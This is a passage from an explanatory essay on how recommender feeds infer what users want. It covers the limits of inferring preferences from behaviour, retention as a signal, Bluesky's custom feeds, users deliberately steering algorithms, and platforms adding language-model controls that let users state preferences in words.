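Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that real platforms have far more data than session lengths, and defenders of inference hope this extra data will reveal what people want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn if they already knew what a person would do in every possible situation. Watching that person further would tell the observer nothing new.

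They describe a person with two components. One is a reward function, which gives a score to every action in every situation and represents what the person wants. The other is a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. The observer sees only the product:

planner(reward function) = behaviour

The observer has to infer both what a person wants (the reward function) and how they turn wants into actions (the planner) from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any pattern of behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

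A viewer might watch documentaries on Saturday mornings and celebrity gossip at midnight. Each row of this table accounts for this behaviour perfectly.

| What the viewer wants | How the viewer acts on it | What would serve the viewer at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Documentaries in the morning, gossip at midnight | Always picks what they want most | Gossip |
| Gossip in the morning, documentaries at midnight | Always picks what they want least | A documentary |
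| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine | It makes no difference |
| Documentaries at both times | Gives in to temptation when tired | A documentary, or going to bed |

The top three rows apply constructions that Armstrong and Mindermann use for any behaviour. The bottom row is the kind of explanation a friend might give. All four predict the same clicks, so even if a ranking model predicted this viewer's clicks without error, its makers would not know which row was true. An experiment wouldn't help, because it would only show what the viewer does in one more situation, and every row can be extended to match the result.

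Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce each explanation, and by that measure the strange explanations are very simple. Once a program contains the viewer's behaviour, a line or two more turns it into the explanation that the viewer wants exactly what they did, or that they want nothing. Reversing both the wants and the planner also adds little code, so preferring the simplest explanation cannot distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

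The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's many weaknesses in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number can shift what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible explanation is longer, and they call this a conjecture. They prove only that the strange explanations are simple, and even those proofs assume a reasonable programming language.

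Their poker example shows how the same action can come from opposite wants. Alice holds a full house, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and think, based on her cards, that she will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand.

People work out what others want all the time and often agree about it. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what a lapse looks like, and that nobody could have learnt these from observing behaviour alone. Their result therefore allows for successful inference, but only if it starts with such assumptions.

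This problem applies to both sides of the dispute over feeds. Defenders of the revealed-preference view, the top row of the table, need a reason from outside the log to prefer it, since the log fits the other rows just as well. Critics who are sure that reading gossip at midnight is a lapse need one too.

### What could separate wants from lapses

Platforms can learn something about what people want from their behaviour in calmer moments. Some platforms let users add reminders to take a break. In the two-self model, a break gives the reflective self a chance to take over. If the user still wants more, the break changes little, but if only the impulsive self was keeping them there, they will probably leave. If many people leave at the reminder, the platform learns that its feed is moreish without having to ask them. It can learn something similar by turning on autoplay. If viewing of celebrity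 gossip then rises much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

These signals come from behaviour, so the case against inference is narrower than it may seem. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the conclusions depend on the designer's view of how a break or autoplay affects people, which the data cannot supply. Someone has to decide whether the choice made at the reminder counts for more than the twenty swipes before it.

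Users can also adjust their behaviour to send the system a message. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-self model to users who try to train the feed. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The reflective self decides whether to start listening, and the impulsive self decides how long to continue. The listener stays longer when the singer's songs are playing, so a system that maximises engagement tends to play them.

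The listener can steer the system by refusing the singer's songs, but that means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Where other users' habits pull the system strongly towards the singer, Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile only for a listener who looks far enough ahead:

planning horizon > B/(B − A)

Suppose a listener is tempted by a singer but would benefit more from calm music. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the listener has to look more than five recommendations ahead to resist the singer. If the singer is worth 9, that threshold rises to ten. The hardest temptations to train away are therefore those nearly as good as what the user really wants. Users who don't look far enough ahead give in, and the system keeps recommending the singer.

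A button can reduce this burden, even if pressing it is slightly annoying, because the annoyance makes the press a credible sign that the user objects. In the example with values of 10 and 8, suppose that the singer's songs hold the listener twice as long as calm music does and that the annoyance of pressing the button counts as a loss of 1. The required horizon then falls from 5 to 3.5. This is a best case for buttons, since Shirali assumes that the system understands the signal perfectly and that users know what is good for them. Field tests are needed to show how real buttons perform.

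A platform could more directly ask people how long they meant to spend and compare their answers with how long they stayed. On the stickier feed above, users would say they meant to view five items, but the log would show nine. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising the difference, since a user who never opens the app has no overrun. They suggest using surveys to find out which kinds of content are moreish, then relying on the much larger supply of behavioural data wherever the surveys and behaviour agree.

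Anwar and colleagues build a recommender on an explicit assumption about error. They give each item an enrichment, the value a person gets from it, and a temptation, its immediate appeal. Choices and ratings both mix the two:

choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

The crucial assumption is that f is larger than c, meaning that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they pick it. This seems reasonable because rating usually involves more reflection. The assumption can hold even if temptation also affects ratings.

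Asking for ratings gives the platform a second equation, but the platform can't solve the pair correctly unless it is right about whether people are more reflective when choosing or when rating. Suppose an item has a choice score of 7 and a rating score of 5. If c is 0.25 and f is 0.75, the item's enrichment is 4 and its temptation is 8, which makes it like a bowl of chips. If the weights are swapped, so that people are more reflective when choosing than when rating, the same scores give an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 4, which makes the item like salad.

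Knowing how enriching an item is is also not enough to decide what to recommend. One of the paper's authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight. People often have more tempting things to do, so Anwar and colleagues try to maximise the enrichment people actually consume. If a user would otherwise be gambling online, a popular science show may do more good than a more enriching lecture that the user will ignore. If the user would otherwise be revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be one dull enough that the student goes back to work.

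The researchers tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, and it beat recommenders that relied only on clicks or only on ratings. Where the alternatives to the platform were worse for people than its own items, the click-based recommender beat the ratings-based one because it kept people away from those alternatives. A further test used real film ratings from MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. These tests show that the method works if its assumptions about people hold, but they cannot show whether those assumptions are true of real users.

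A platform that assumes users never lapse can do a good deal without asking them what they want. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models users who always choose the most useful item on offer. A few of them prefer niche items, but the system favours popular ones. By showing a mix early on, a patient platform can discover who these users are and come close to the best possible result for both engagement and usefulness. This addresses one failure of engagement-based ranking, but it does not apply to the guest with the chips, who did not choose the most useful option.

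### Does coming back show that people are satisfied?

A defender of inference can accept all this and propose retention as a better behavioural measure. On this view, people may swipe on impulse, but deciding day after day to return to an app is a more considered act. If users keep coming back for months, the feed must be doing them some good. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms, similarly defines retention as the active choice to use a platform.

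The two-self model gives this reply some support, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. A visit therefore shows that the user expects to gain something, but not how much. The user in the earlier example returns both to the original feed, which gives a welfare of 4, and to the stickier one, which gives 1. Retention is the same until the feed becomes so sticky that the user leaves for good.

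Across many users, retention is more informative, because their alternatives differ. A user will visit if the average value of an item, counting the wasted ones, is higher than W, the value of their outside option. On the original feed, a session of six items includes five wanted ones worth 2 each, an average of 1.67 per item. The stickier feed provides the same total value over nine items, an average of 1.11. If users' outside options range evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, everyone visits the original feed, but 39% abandon the stickier one. Those who remain have sessions of nine items, so the stickier feed would still look like a success to a platform that measured only active users, whereas counting visitors would reveal the loss.

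Now suppose the alternatives are poorer, with W between 0.5 and 1. Nobody leaves the stickier feed, so retention stays the same even though every user is worse off than before. A decline in welfare therefore lowers retention only when some users have alternatives good enough to leave for. Retention is least informative about a platform that people feel they cannot do without, for instance because all their friends are on it.

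The reply also assumes that users choose reflectively to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues note one exception, in which a friend embeds a video in a message and the user starts watching before deciding to. Notifications plausibly work the same way. Kleinberg and colleagues' model also leaves out habit, since its users never change, and Zou and colleagues suggested that habit or compulsion might bring people back to a recommender that frustrates them. If opening the app is itself impulsive, return visits are ambiguous in the same way as swipes.

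Evidence from platforms shows that retention reflects some things that short-term engagement does not. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for low-quality material such as clickbait. After a month the group was more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-like. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group.

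In both cases, the feed that most people would call better retained users better over time, as the retention reply predicts. But staff at both companies had already decided what counted as low quality and built a score for it. Return visits confirmed that the score was worth using, but they were not how the companies discovered clickbait. The workshop's participants also reported that users kept on roughly chronological feeds came back less, for months or years, than users of the ranked feed. Under the model's assumptions, this favours prediction, although the ranked feeds in those experiments used many signals besides engagement.

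Retention is also hard to optimise directly. A return visit next month could be due to any of the hundreds of items somebody saw this month, or to none of them. Cunningham and colleagues say that finding the best weights by experiment would take many large, long-running trials, while estimates from ordinary logs are biased by unobserved differences between users. Companies therefore look for behaviour within a session that can stand in for retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) starts with people who were active on at most one day a week, finds actions that tend to precede a rise to three or more days, and uses those actions as rewards.

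*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest method based on users' revisiting behaviour that raised long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million people. But this approach also returns the platform to rewarding what people do during a session, now chosen because it predicts return visits. If retention is a weak sign of welfare, a substitute for retention is likely to be a weaker one. The paper's stated reason for pursuing retention is that sustained engagement brings growth and revenue. That is a sound business goal, but it differs from the host's.

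### Functional misalignment

The two-self model explains how engagement and welfare can diverge, but it does not explain why a learning system would drift towards content that engages people without benefiting them. Lerman (2026) offers a reason in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. Functional misalignment is a systematic mismatch between what a system is optimised to do, which is to predict observable behaviour, and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. It is called "functional" because the system is working as designed.

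Lerman's explanation starts from the claim that fast emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, because they are more frequent and more alike from one person to the next. Anger at an insult looks much the same in a million users, while interest in bridge engineering varies from person to person. A system that learns from large numbers of reactions will therefore come to rely on the fast ones. Collaborative filtering should be especially prone to this, because it works best where people resemble one another.

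Feedback then strengthens the tendency, because people's reactions to one selection shape the next. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which participants judged songs by unknown artists and saw them ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but which ones varied widely between groups that started under identical conditions. The songs' quality, as measured in a group without the ranking, poorly predicted their success. MusicLab used a single popularity list and no personalisation, so it supports the general point about feedback better than any specific claim about modern feeds.

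Third, Lerman attributes effects on whole populations, such as political hostility and harm to teenagers' mental health, to the same process, while noting that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the mental health problems. The paper is a theoretical synthesis and reports no new experiment, so its unified explanation remains a hypothesis. If Lerman is right, more behavioural data won't cancel out the errors in what a feed infers, because they are all biased towards impulse.

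Lerman concludes that neither more behavioural data nor more accurate prediction will close the gap, and that better prediction of the wrong target may widen it. This is right about more of the same data, since another hundred swipes from a tired viewer at midnight will not reveal whether the viewer wanted to be there. It is too strong if it covers all behaviour, because what people do at a break, or when they have somewhere better to go, provides information that the swipes do not. Lerman's proposals include asking people directly, through surveys and prompts designed to draw out their reflective preferences, and following them over time in case the feed has changed what they want.

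## The case for choosing your own sources

Some critics of engagement-based ranking go further than Lerman and would take the choice of content away from the platform entirely. They think a good feed is one whose reader has chosen each source.

Most of the tools for choosing your own sources are older than the ranked feed. Readers can use a chronological feed, or YouTube's subscriptions page instead of its home page. Many blogs and news sites publish a list of their new articles in a standard format called RSS, and a program can combine these lists into one. Newsletters do much the same by email. Readers can also mute words to hide any post that contains them, or use a browser extension to block the panels where a site suggests what to watch next.

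A reader who follows forty accounts in chronological order replaces both of the platform's steps, selecting candidates by choosing the accounts and ranking posts by time. Graber (2023) points out in *Algorithmic choice* that this is also an algorithm, though a very simple one. Graber, who ran the social network Bluesky at the time, objects only to algorithms that direct people's attention without letting them see or control how.

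People who curate their own feeds want to set the criterion for what they see. A platform can reorder a ranked feed by changing one weight, but it cannot do that to a list of RSS subscriptions. Subscriptions also stay the same when someone opens a clip about a celebrity trial out of boredom, whereas a predictive feed may then show them more such clips.

The two-self model of Kleinberg and colleagues supports letting readers choose their own sources. A reader usually picks sources in a calm moment, so the reflective self decides what the impulsive self can read later. A list of forty accounts also runs out of new posts, which a recommended feed hardly ever does.

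A fixed list has drawbacks too. It doesn't change when the reader's interests do, and it selects posts almost entirely by author. Someone who follows an economist for posts about housing also gets the economist's holiday photographs, and misses the week's best post about housing if someone they don't follow wrote it. Muting words can hide some of the photographs, but it can't add posts from authors outside the list.

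### How a custom feed works

Bluesky tries to let readers choose by something other than author. It is a network of short public posts, much like early Twitter, and it runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that lets outsiders read those posts and build services on them. In May 2023 it introduced custom feeds. Each is a rule for selecting posts that somebody has written and that anyone can use. AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, a guide for developers, describes what happens when a reader opens one:

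1. The reader's app asks Bluesky's server for the feed.
2. Bluesky's server looks up which outside server runs it.
3. It sends that server a request, signed with the reader's key, so the feed's server can tell who is asking.
4. The feed's server applies its rule and returns a bare list of post addresses.
5. Bluesky's server fills in the text, authors and like counts, and sends the finished feed to the app.

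The feed's maker can choose any rule for step 4. Many monitor a live stream of everything people publish on the network and keep the posts that match a keyword. For example, Bluesky's *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023) describes a popular science feed that includes any post with a test-tube emoji. Others list approved accounts or use machine learning.

A subscriber only has to find a feed in the app's Feeds tab or an outside directory and pin it to their home screen. They can also make the chronological feed their main one and remove Discover, the personalised feed that Bluesky supplies by default (Suder, 2024, *A complete guide to Bluesky*).

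Most subscribers choose feeds whose rules somebody else wrote. For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 feed makers and two developers of the tools they use. One maker runs a news feed that accepts posts only from news organisations on a vetted list. Another lets readers add a post to the feed by replying to it with a particular word. Some makers set a rule and leave it alone, while others welcome newcomers and remove spam, and one compared the job to a librarian's.

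### Building feeds and finding them

In 2023, making a custom feed took some programming skill. Outside developers have since built tools that make it easier, and 21 of the 24 makers used them. Even so, some makers who got a text-matching pattern to work did not understand how it worked, and changed it as little as possible.

The number of feeds on Bluesky has grown quickly. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) reports 40,398 in April 2024, and Zhou and colleagues found 97,719 in January 2026. They could retrieve details for 88,302 of these, of which about 39,000 had no likes. Among the rest, the median feed had three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. The researchers used likes as a proxy for subscribers because Bluesky does not publish who has pinned a feed. This will miss some readers, but probably too few to change the finding that most feeds have small audiences.

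Readers have trouble finding feeds that suit them. One feed maker complained that the Feeds tab still offers newcomers the top feeds from two years ago, all in English and often about the United States. Another had sent thousands of messages to people who might like a feed about a particular game. Nearly all of this work is unpaid, and the developer of one widely used tool said donations no longer covered its server costs.

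The most-liked custom feed on Bluesky, For You, is an awkward case for people who favour choosing their own sources, because it uses collaborative filtering. According to its home page, *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*, it finds people who liked the same posts as the reader and shows what else they have liked recently. Willison (2026) reports in *Serving the For You feed* that about 72,000 people use it and that its maker, who goes by spacecowboy, runs it on a gaming PC in a living room. For comparison, spacecowboy says in *serving the for you feed* that about a million people like something on Bluesky each day.

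When people could choose any rule, their favourite was one that infers their tastes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the most popular feeds in this open system still reproduce the big platforms' personalised algorithms. That is fair, but For You differs from those algorithms in ways that matter to people who want control. It works from likes, which people press deliberately, and its site shows which of a reader's likes led to a given post. A reader who tires of it can unpin it without leaving the network. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes another such feed, which Jonathan Stray presented in September 2026. Its settings panel shows every stage of the ranking. Both feeds support the claim that people should choose their own filter, which is a weaker claim than that they should filter by hand.

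### The Mastodon objection

Mastodon, an older open network with a chronological home feed, advertises that it has "no algorithms or ads to waste your time". Critics of self-made curation think it has stayed small because it showed people what they asked for rather than what they react to. Newcomers had to find the right accounts for themselves, and until they did, the feed was either too quiet or too busy. Most people found it less useful than a feed that adapted to their behaviour.

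*Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) rightly argues that recommendations are especially important for new users, who follow few accounts. Self-made feeds are also hard for newcomers, because they are empty until users choose some sources. Suder suggests starting with other people's choices. A newcomer can follow a "starter pack", a ready-made list of accounts, or subscribe to a feed on a topic and then follow the interesting people in it.

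It is much harder to show that Mastodon stayed small because its feed ignores what people react to. Its size could also be due to asking newcomers to choose a server, or to people's tendency to join networks their friends already use. Bluesky has grown to more than 45 million accounts, but it provides a personalised feed by default, so its growth isn't evidence that people want to curate their own feeds.

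Better evidence for the objection comes from the platform staff quoted earlier, who said that users who were kept on roughly chronological feeds came back less. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, found something similar in interviews with 34 users of Chinese apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. Three had switched off personalisation, and all three switched it back on because the feed had become much less relevant. However, they had not replaced the platform's predictions with sources they chose themselves.

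The objection shows that a self-made feed is a poor default for people who will not spend time on it. It does not show that such a feed works badly for people who do, just as return visits do not show that a ranked feed works well for its users.

### Liking and skipping on purpose

Many people who never leave a platform's own feed curate it indirectly. Of the 34 people Li and colleagues interviewed, 20 deliberately ignored or swiped past posts to see fewer like them. Nineteen ran searches to change their recommendations, 14 clicked on posts for the same reason and four lingered on them. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback, meaning that people deliberately use actions the platform treats as natural behaviour to tell it something. One woman swiped past posts instead of pressing "not interested" because she thought too many presses might keep a post from people who needed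 it.

Most of the 34 people interviewed were between 18 and 25, and a sample this small cannot show how common the habit is. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, looked for it in an experiment. They built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or replay songs. The player picked the songs at random, so listeners' actions did not affect what came next.

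The researchers varied only what they told people. At the start, they told half the participants that the system would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some that the system would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told the rest nothing new.

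People who thought that likes mattered gave a like or dislike to an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those who thought that listening time mattered. The promise of recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think participants were getting through songs quickly to give the system more to learn from, putting this ahead of enjoying the music.

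Some of this could be obedience, since people told that likes matter may press "like" to please the researchers. Cen and colleagues reply that people in the listening-time group gave fewer likes and dislikes than those who were told nothing new, although their instructions did not mention liking. The effect of promising recommendations is better evidence, because the promise gave no hint about which actions counted.

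The researchers found no sign that information about the system had a larger effect on people who expected recommendations. This fits less well with the idea that people were trying to improve their recommendations. People who expected none had nothing to improve, so they may have been acting from habit or trying to help the study. The experiment also did not test whether these tactics get people better recommendations.

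Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it. About 47% described doing so on real platforms, though that figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten runs and the results varied widely. One participant, for example, gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted more punk. Another sometimes withheld likes from songs they enjoyed, to avoid a feed full of similar ones.

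A behavioural signal may therefore already be a deliberate message to the platform. A platform that treats the thumbs-up as a revealed preference will be wrong about the song, though it may be right that the user wants punk. The meaning of an action also depends on what the user believes about the system. Cen and colleagues give the example of a platform that tests a new algorithm and sees likes go up. Users may prefer the new recommendations, or they may dislike them and be pressing "like" more often to correct them.

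Defenders of inference therefore cannot assume that a log records natural reactions, and critics who say that behaviour reveals only impulses have to accept that some swipes are deliberate requests. These work only if the system interprets them as the user intended, and it often doesn't. One person Li and colleagues interviewed had moved on from the volleyball anime *Haikyuu!!* to another series and searched for the new one, but the app kept recommending the old one.

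### Rating things for other people's benefit

Collaborative filtering draws on everyone's behaviour, so a user can also signal to the algorithm on someone else's behalf. On TikTok, for instance, readers have organised to interact with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm neglects those authors. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of platforms with recommendations and found that 32 had tried to influence what other people see. They then asked when such a campaign can work.

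In their model, a recommender has a table of users' ratings for items. It breaks this table down into patterns of taste, each with a strength (its singular value), and ignores any pattern whose strength is below a limit. A high limit represents a system that cannot afford to explore much. If a group of users all give one item the same rating and rate nothing else, and nobody else rates that item, then:

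strength of the group's pattern = rating × √(number of users)

Suppose four popular videos each have 100 fans, who rate their favourite 5 and everything else 0. Another 16 people rate one niche video 5 and everything else 0. The rating pattern for each popular video has a strength of 5 × √100 = 50, and the niche pattern has a strength of 5 × √16 = 20. If the system drops patterns weaker than 30, it drops the niche one. It then predicts that the 16 people will like nothing, and shows them something popular.

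Now 30 fans of each popular video, 120 people in total, give the niche video a rating of 4, although they have no interest in it. The strength of the weakest pattern in the table rises from 20 to about 35, so the system keeps every pattern. The 16 people who like the niche video are recommended it, and the 120 are still recommended their own favourites because they rated those higher. All 120 new ratings misstate the raters' tastes, but they make the recommendations more accurate.

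Fedorova and colleagues prove that this works whenever the false rating is high enough to lift the niche pattern above the limit but lower than the rating every mainstream user gives their favourite. The platform also gains if it values engagement, because the protest increases engagement. People with other niche tastes gain nothing, because nobody has boosted what they like.

The proof assumes that mainstream and niche users have no tastes in common, that the people being helped like only one item, and that everyone in the campaign gives it the same rating. These are strong assumptions, and the researchers relax some of them in further results. To be sure of choosing a rating that works, a campaign would also need to know things that platforms do not publish, such as the limit, although good estimates can be enough.

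A simulation with real reading histories suggests that the effect does not depend on all of these assumptions. Fedorova and colleagues trained a language model on data from 85,238 users of Goodreads, a site where people keep track of books, to recommend two out of four new titles. They then altered the histories of 80% of the readers of popular books, as if each had deliberately shelved one of ten neglected books and interacted with an older book by one of the ten authors. Before the change, when the alternatives were by popular authors, the model recommended the neglected books to between 7% and 58% of the test readers who had actually shelved them. Afterwards the figure was at least 90% for every book, and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, each book had only 10 to 26 such readers, and a real campaign would struggle to recruit four in five mainstream readers. The researchers expect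 smaller campaigns to work too, but they did not test any.

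## The case for telling the feed what you want in words

The listener who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated, hoping for more punk, could have made that request in one sentence. But the player had nowhere to write it, and until recently a recommender could have done little with it. Platforms could either infer what people wanted from their behaviour or provide settings and leave users to adjust them.

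Filtering a feed by keyword can be a lot of work. In an example from Meta's *User Control*, a guide to the settings on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, a vegetarian can hide suggested posts by listing words such as "meat", "steak" and "carnivore diet", but has to think of them all in advance. The filter still lets through a photograph of roast lamb captioned "Sunday at Mum's", and it hides a recipe for replacing meat with lentils.

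Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a request like "I'm vegetarian, please don't show me meat dishes" and judge posts by what they are about. Supporters of written requests argue that people therefore no longer have to choose between letting the feed guess from their behaviour and working through laborious settings. Writing a request takes about as much effort as running a search, and it can include exceptions. For example, someone could ask YouTube for no more news about Donald Trump and still get the rest of its political coverage.

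This position draws on each of the earlier ones by letting the user set the criterion, as people who choose their own sources want, while the system still does the searching. The system can therefore find a good post about housing by an author the user has never heard of, which a list of followed accounts cannot.

### Who built it first

Some supporters predicted that start-ups would build such feeds first, probably for blogs, where readers have few personalised feeds to choose from. They reasoned that large platforms profit from holding people's attention, and that language models cost more to run than existing rankers. They expected the platforms to follow only once a rival threatened them.

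Meta moved early, though. Social Media Today reports that Meta's Instagram began testing a tool called Your Algorithm in October 2025. Instagram released it for Reels, its short videos, on 10 December. "We use AI to summarize your interests based on your activity," Tessa Lyons, a vice president at Instagram, said in Good Morning America's *Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature* (2025). Users can delete interests that the summary gets wrong.

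Instagram users can type in topics they want to see more or less of. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, later updated), changes made in either Reels or Explore, the page for discovering new posts, apply to both. Users can also share their list of interests with their followers.

The tool reached Explore in April 2026, according to Social Media Today, and the main feed in June. In the main feed, people could not use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow, according to the headline of *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026). Following an account is one of the plainest ways to tell a platform what one wants, and a reader who chooses sources carefully might well make this request first. Meta offers separate views that show followed accounts in chronological order or only a user's favourites, but neither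 suits somebody who wants a ranked feed with more of their friends in it.

On Threads, Meta's network for short text posts, users can make similar requests through tools called Dear Algo and Your Algo. These requests last one, three or seven days.

Facebook already let users edit a list of topics when it added a chatbot prompt on 13 October 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that the prompt works for the main feed and Reels. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when somebody presses "interested" or "not interested". A few words in reply could resolve much of the ambiguity, since a person who presses "not interested" on a football clip may dislike football, support the other team or have already seen the goal several times.

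In its announcement, Meta promised "an algorithm you can actually talk to" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). It said recommendations would adapt within the same session.

The platforms have therefore been more willing to act than the prediction about start-ups implied. The conflict of interest behind that prediction remains, because a company that profits from users' attention still decides how much each request affects the feed.

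### How a sentence becomes part of a ranking

The vectors in the television model work like coordinates, and items that appeal to the same people end up close together. If someone watches a lot of baking videos, those videos will form a cluster, but the coordinates have no labels, so the user has nothing to read or correct.

A language model can translate in both directions. From the captions of the videos in a cluster, it can write a label such as "home baking" for the user to keep or delete. In the other direction, it can match a user's sentence to topics that already have coordinates, or a related model can turn the sentence into coordinates directly. The system can then measure how well each video matches the request and add the result to the ranking:

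final score = predicted engagement + b × match with the request

The constant b sets how much the request counts. Suppose a user writes "more cooking, but nothing competitive", and each video has only two coordinates, one for food and one for contests. Real systems use many more coordinates, which rarely have such clear meanings. The request becomes +1 for food and −1 for contests, so a video's match is its food coordinate minus its contest coordinate.

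| Video | Food | Contest | Predicted engagement | Match | Score with b = 0.2 | Score with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking bread | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Cooking competition | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 | −0.1 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Football highlights | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.60 | −0.9 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

With b at 0.2, the system puts the cooking competition first even if it interprets the request perfectly. The bread video ranks higher only when b is above one third. A user who sees the competition at the top cannot tell whether the system misinterpreted the request or gave it too little weight.

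The weight can also change over time. When a Facebook user adds an interest, Meta gives that topic extra weight for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). In the example, b would start high and later fall. A temporary boost makes sense for a new interest because the user has no history with it, so predictions based on behaviour would tend to rank it low. Field tests would be needed to show whether the topic stays in the feed when later behaviour counts against it.

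A request also has to affect the search for candidates. If the candidate pool contains three hundred football clips and no cooking clips, the feed can't show a cooking clip, whatever the value of b.

### Requests work alongside behaviour

Meta's tools let users add written requests to a system that relies mostly on other signals. The list of interests that users can edit is initially based on their activity, and the ranking still uses predictions of engagement.

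Meta had to combine the two kinds of signal some years earlier, with its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons. Meta (2022) explained that likes and other interactions gave its models billions of examples to learn from, while the buttons provided far fewer. Meta valued the presses because they were direct, but its engineers had to fit them into a system that already used thousands of signals. Written requests carry more information than button presses, but they are likely to be scarce too, because most people open a feed to look at it rather than write to it.

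### What a few sentences are worth

Supporters can reply that a sentence carries much more information than a click. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) tested this with films. The researchers gave a language model a person's description of the films they liked, followed by the words "Then I would also like", and had the model complete the sentence with a title. They also tried using a list of films the person liked, combining the list with the description, and adding what the person disliked. They found that the models could compete with other recommenders when little was known about a user, which is where collaborative filtering is weakest.

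The boldest claim for text comes from *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, by Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues. Using six large datasets from Amazon and Goodreads, they gave GPT-5, a language model, item descriptions and each user's past reviews, without training it on the task. They compared its recommendations with those of a carefully tuned collaborative filter trained on increasingly large samples of the interaction data.

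The filter needed about a million interactions to catch up. It did so somewhere between 300,000 and 1 million on the Goodreads datasets, and between 800,000 and 10 million on the Amazon datasets.

The interactions in the title came from all the users in the training data. The result means that a model with broad knowledge of books and products, plus a few reviews, can substitute for a fairly large pool of other people's behaviour. It does not mean that one person's review is worth a million of that person's clicks. A platform with billions of interactions is far beyond the point where the filter matched the model.

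For such a platform, it matters more that when Cruz and colleagues combined text and interactions, the combination beat every individual model. To find out why the reviews did so well without any interactions, the researchers had language models break the text down into thousands of characteristics, along with each user's stated preferences about them. These predicted people's choices as well as the original text did. This fits the idea that a review mentions characteristics that many items share, such as a novel being "too slow in the middle", whereas an interaction records one choice.

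Feeds will probably gain less from what users write than bookshops will. Someone who spends ten hours on a novel may write a paragraph about it, but hardly anyone reviews a twenty-second clip. People making a request also have to predict what they will like, while reviewers judge something they have already tried.

Describing tastes in words can lose information too. In *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, Agah (2026) compared a numerical profile that aggregated people's viewing history on a streaming platform with a description that a language model wrote from the same history. The numerical profile worked better for the roughly four-fifths of users with habitual tastes, while the written description worked better for those who were exploring, whose next choices differed in theme from their earlier ones.

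The written profiles also pulled recommendations towards popular titles. Each list of recommendations was slightly more varied, but the lists together covered much less of the catalogue. The users in this test wrote nothing themselves, so it is weak evidence about requests. It is more relevant to the lists of interests that Instagram shows its users. A label such as "cooking" is easy to correct, but it drops details that the numbers keep, such as a taste for cooks who don't talk, so a platform has good reason to keep the numbers as well.

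### Ranking by values

People may also care about what a post encourages, whatever its topic. A user might be happy to read about money but tired of people showing off. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed that people can steer by such preferences. Users set them through survey answers and sliders instead of written requests, but the feed still uses a language model to read the posts.

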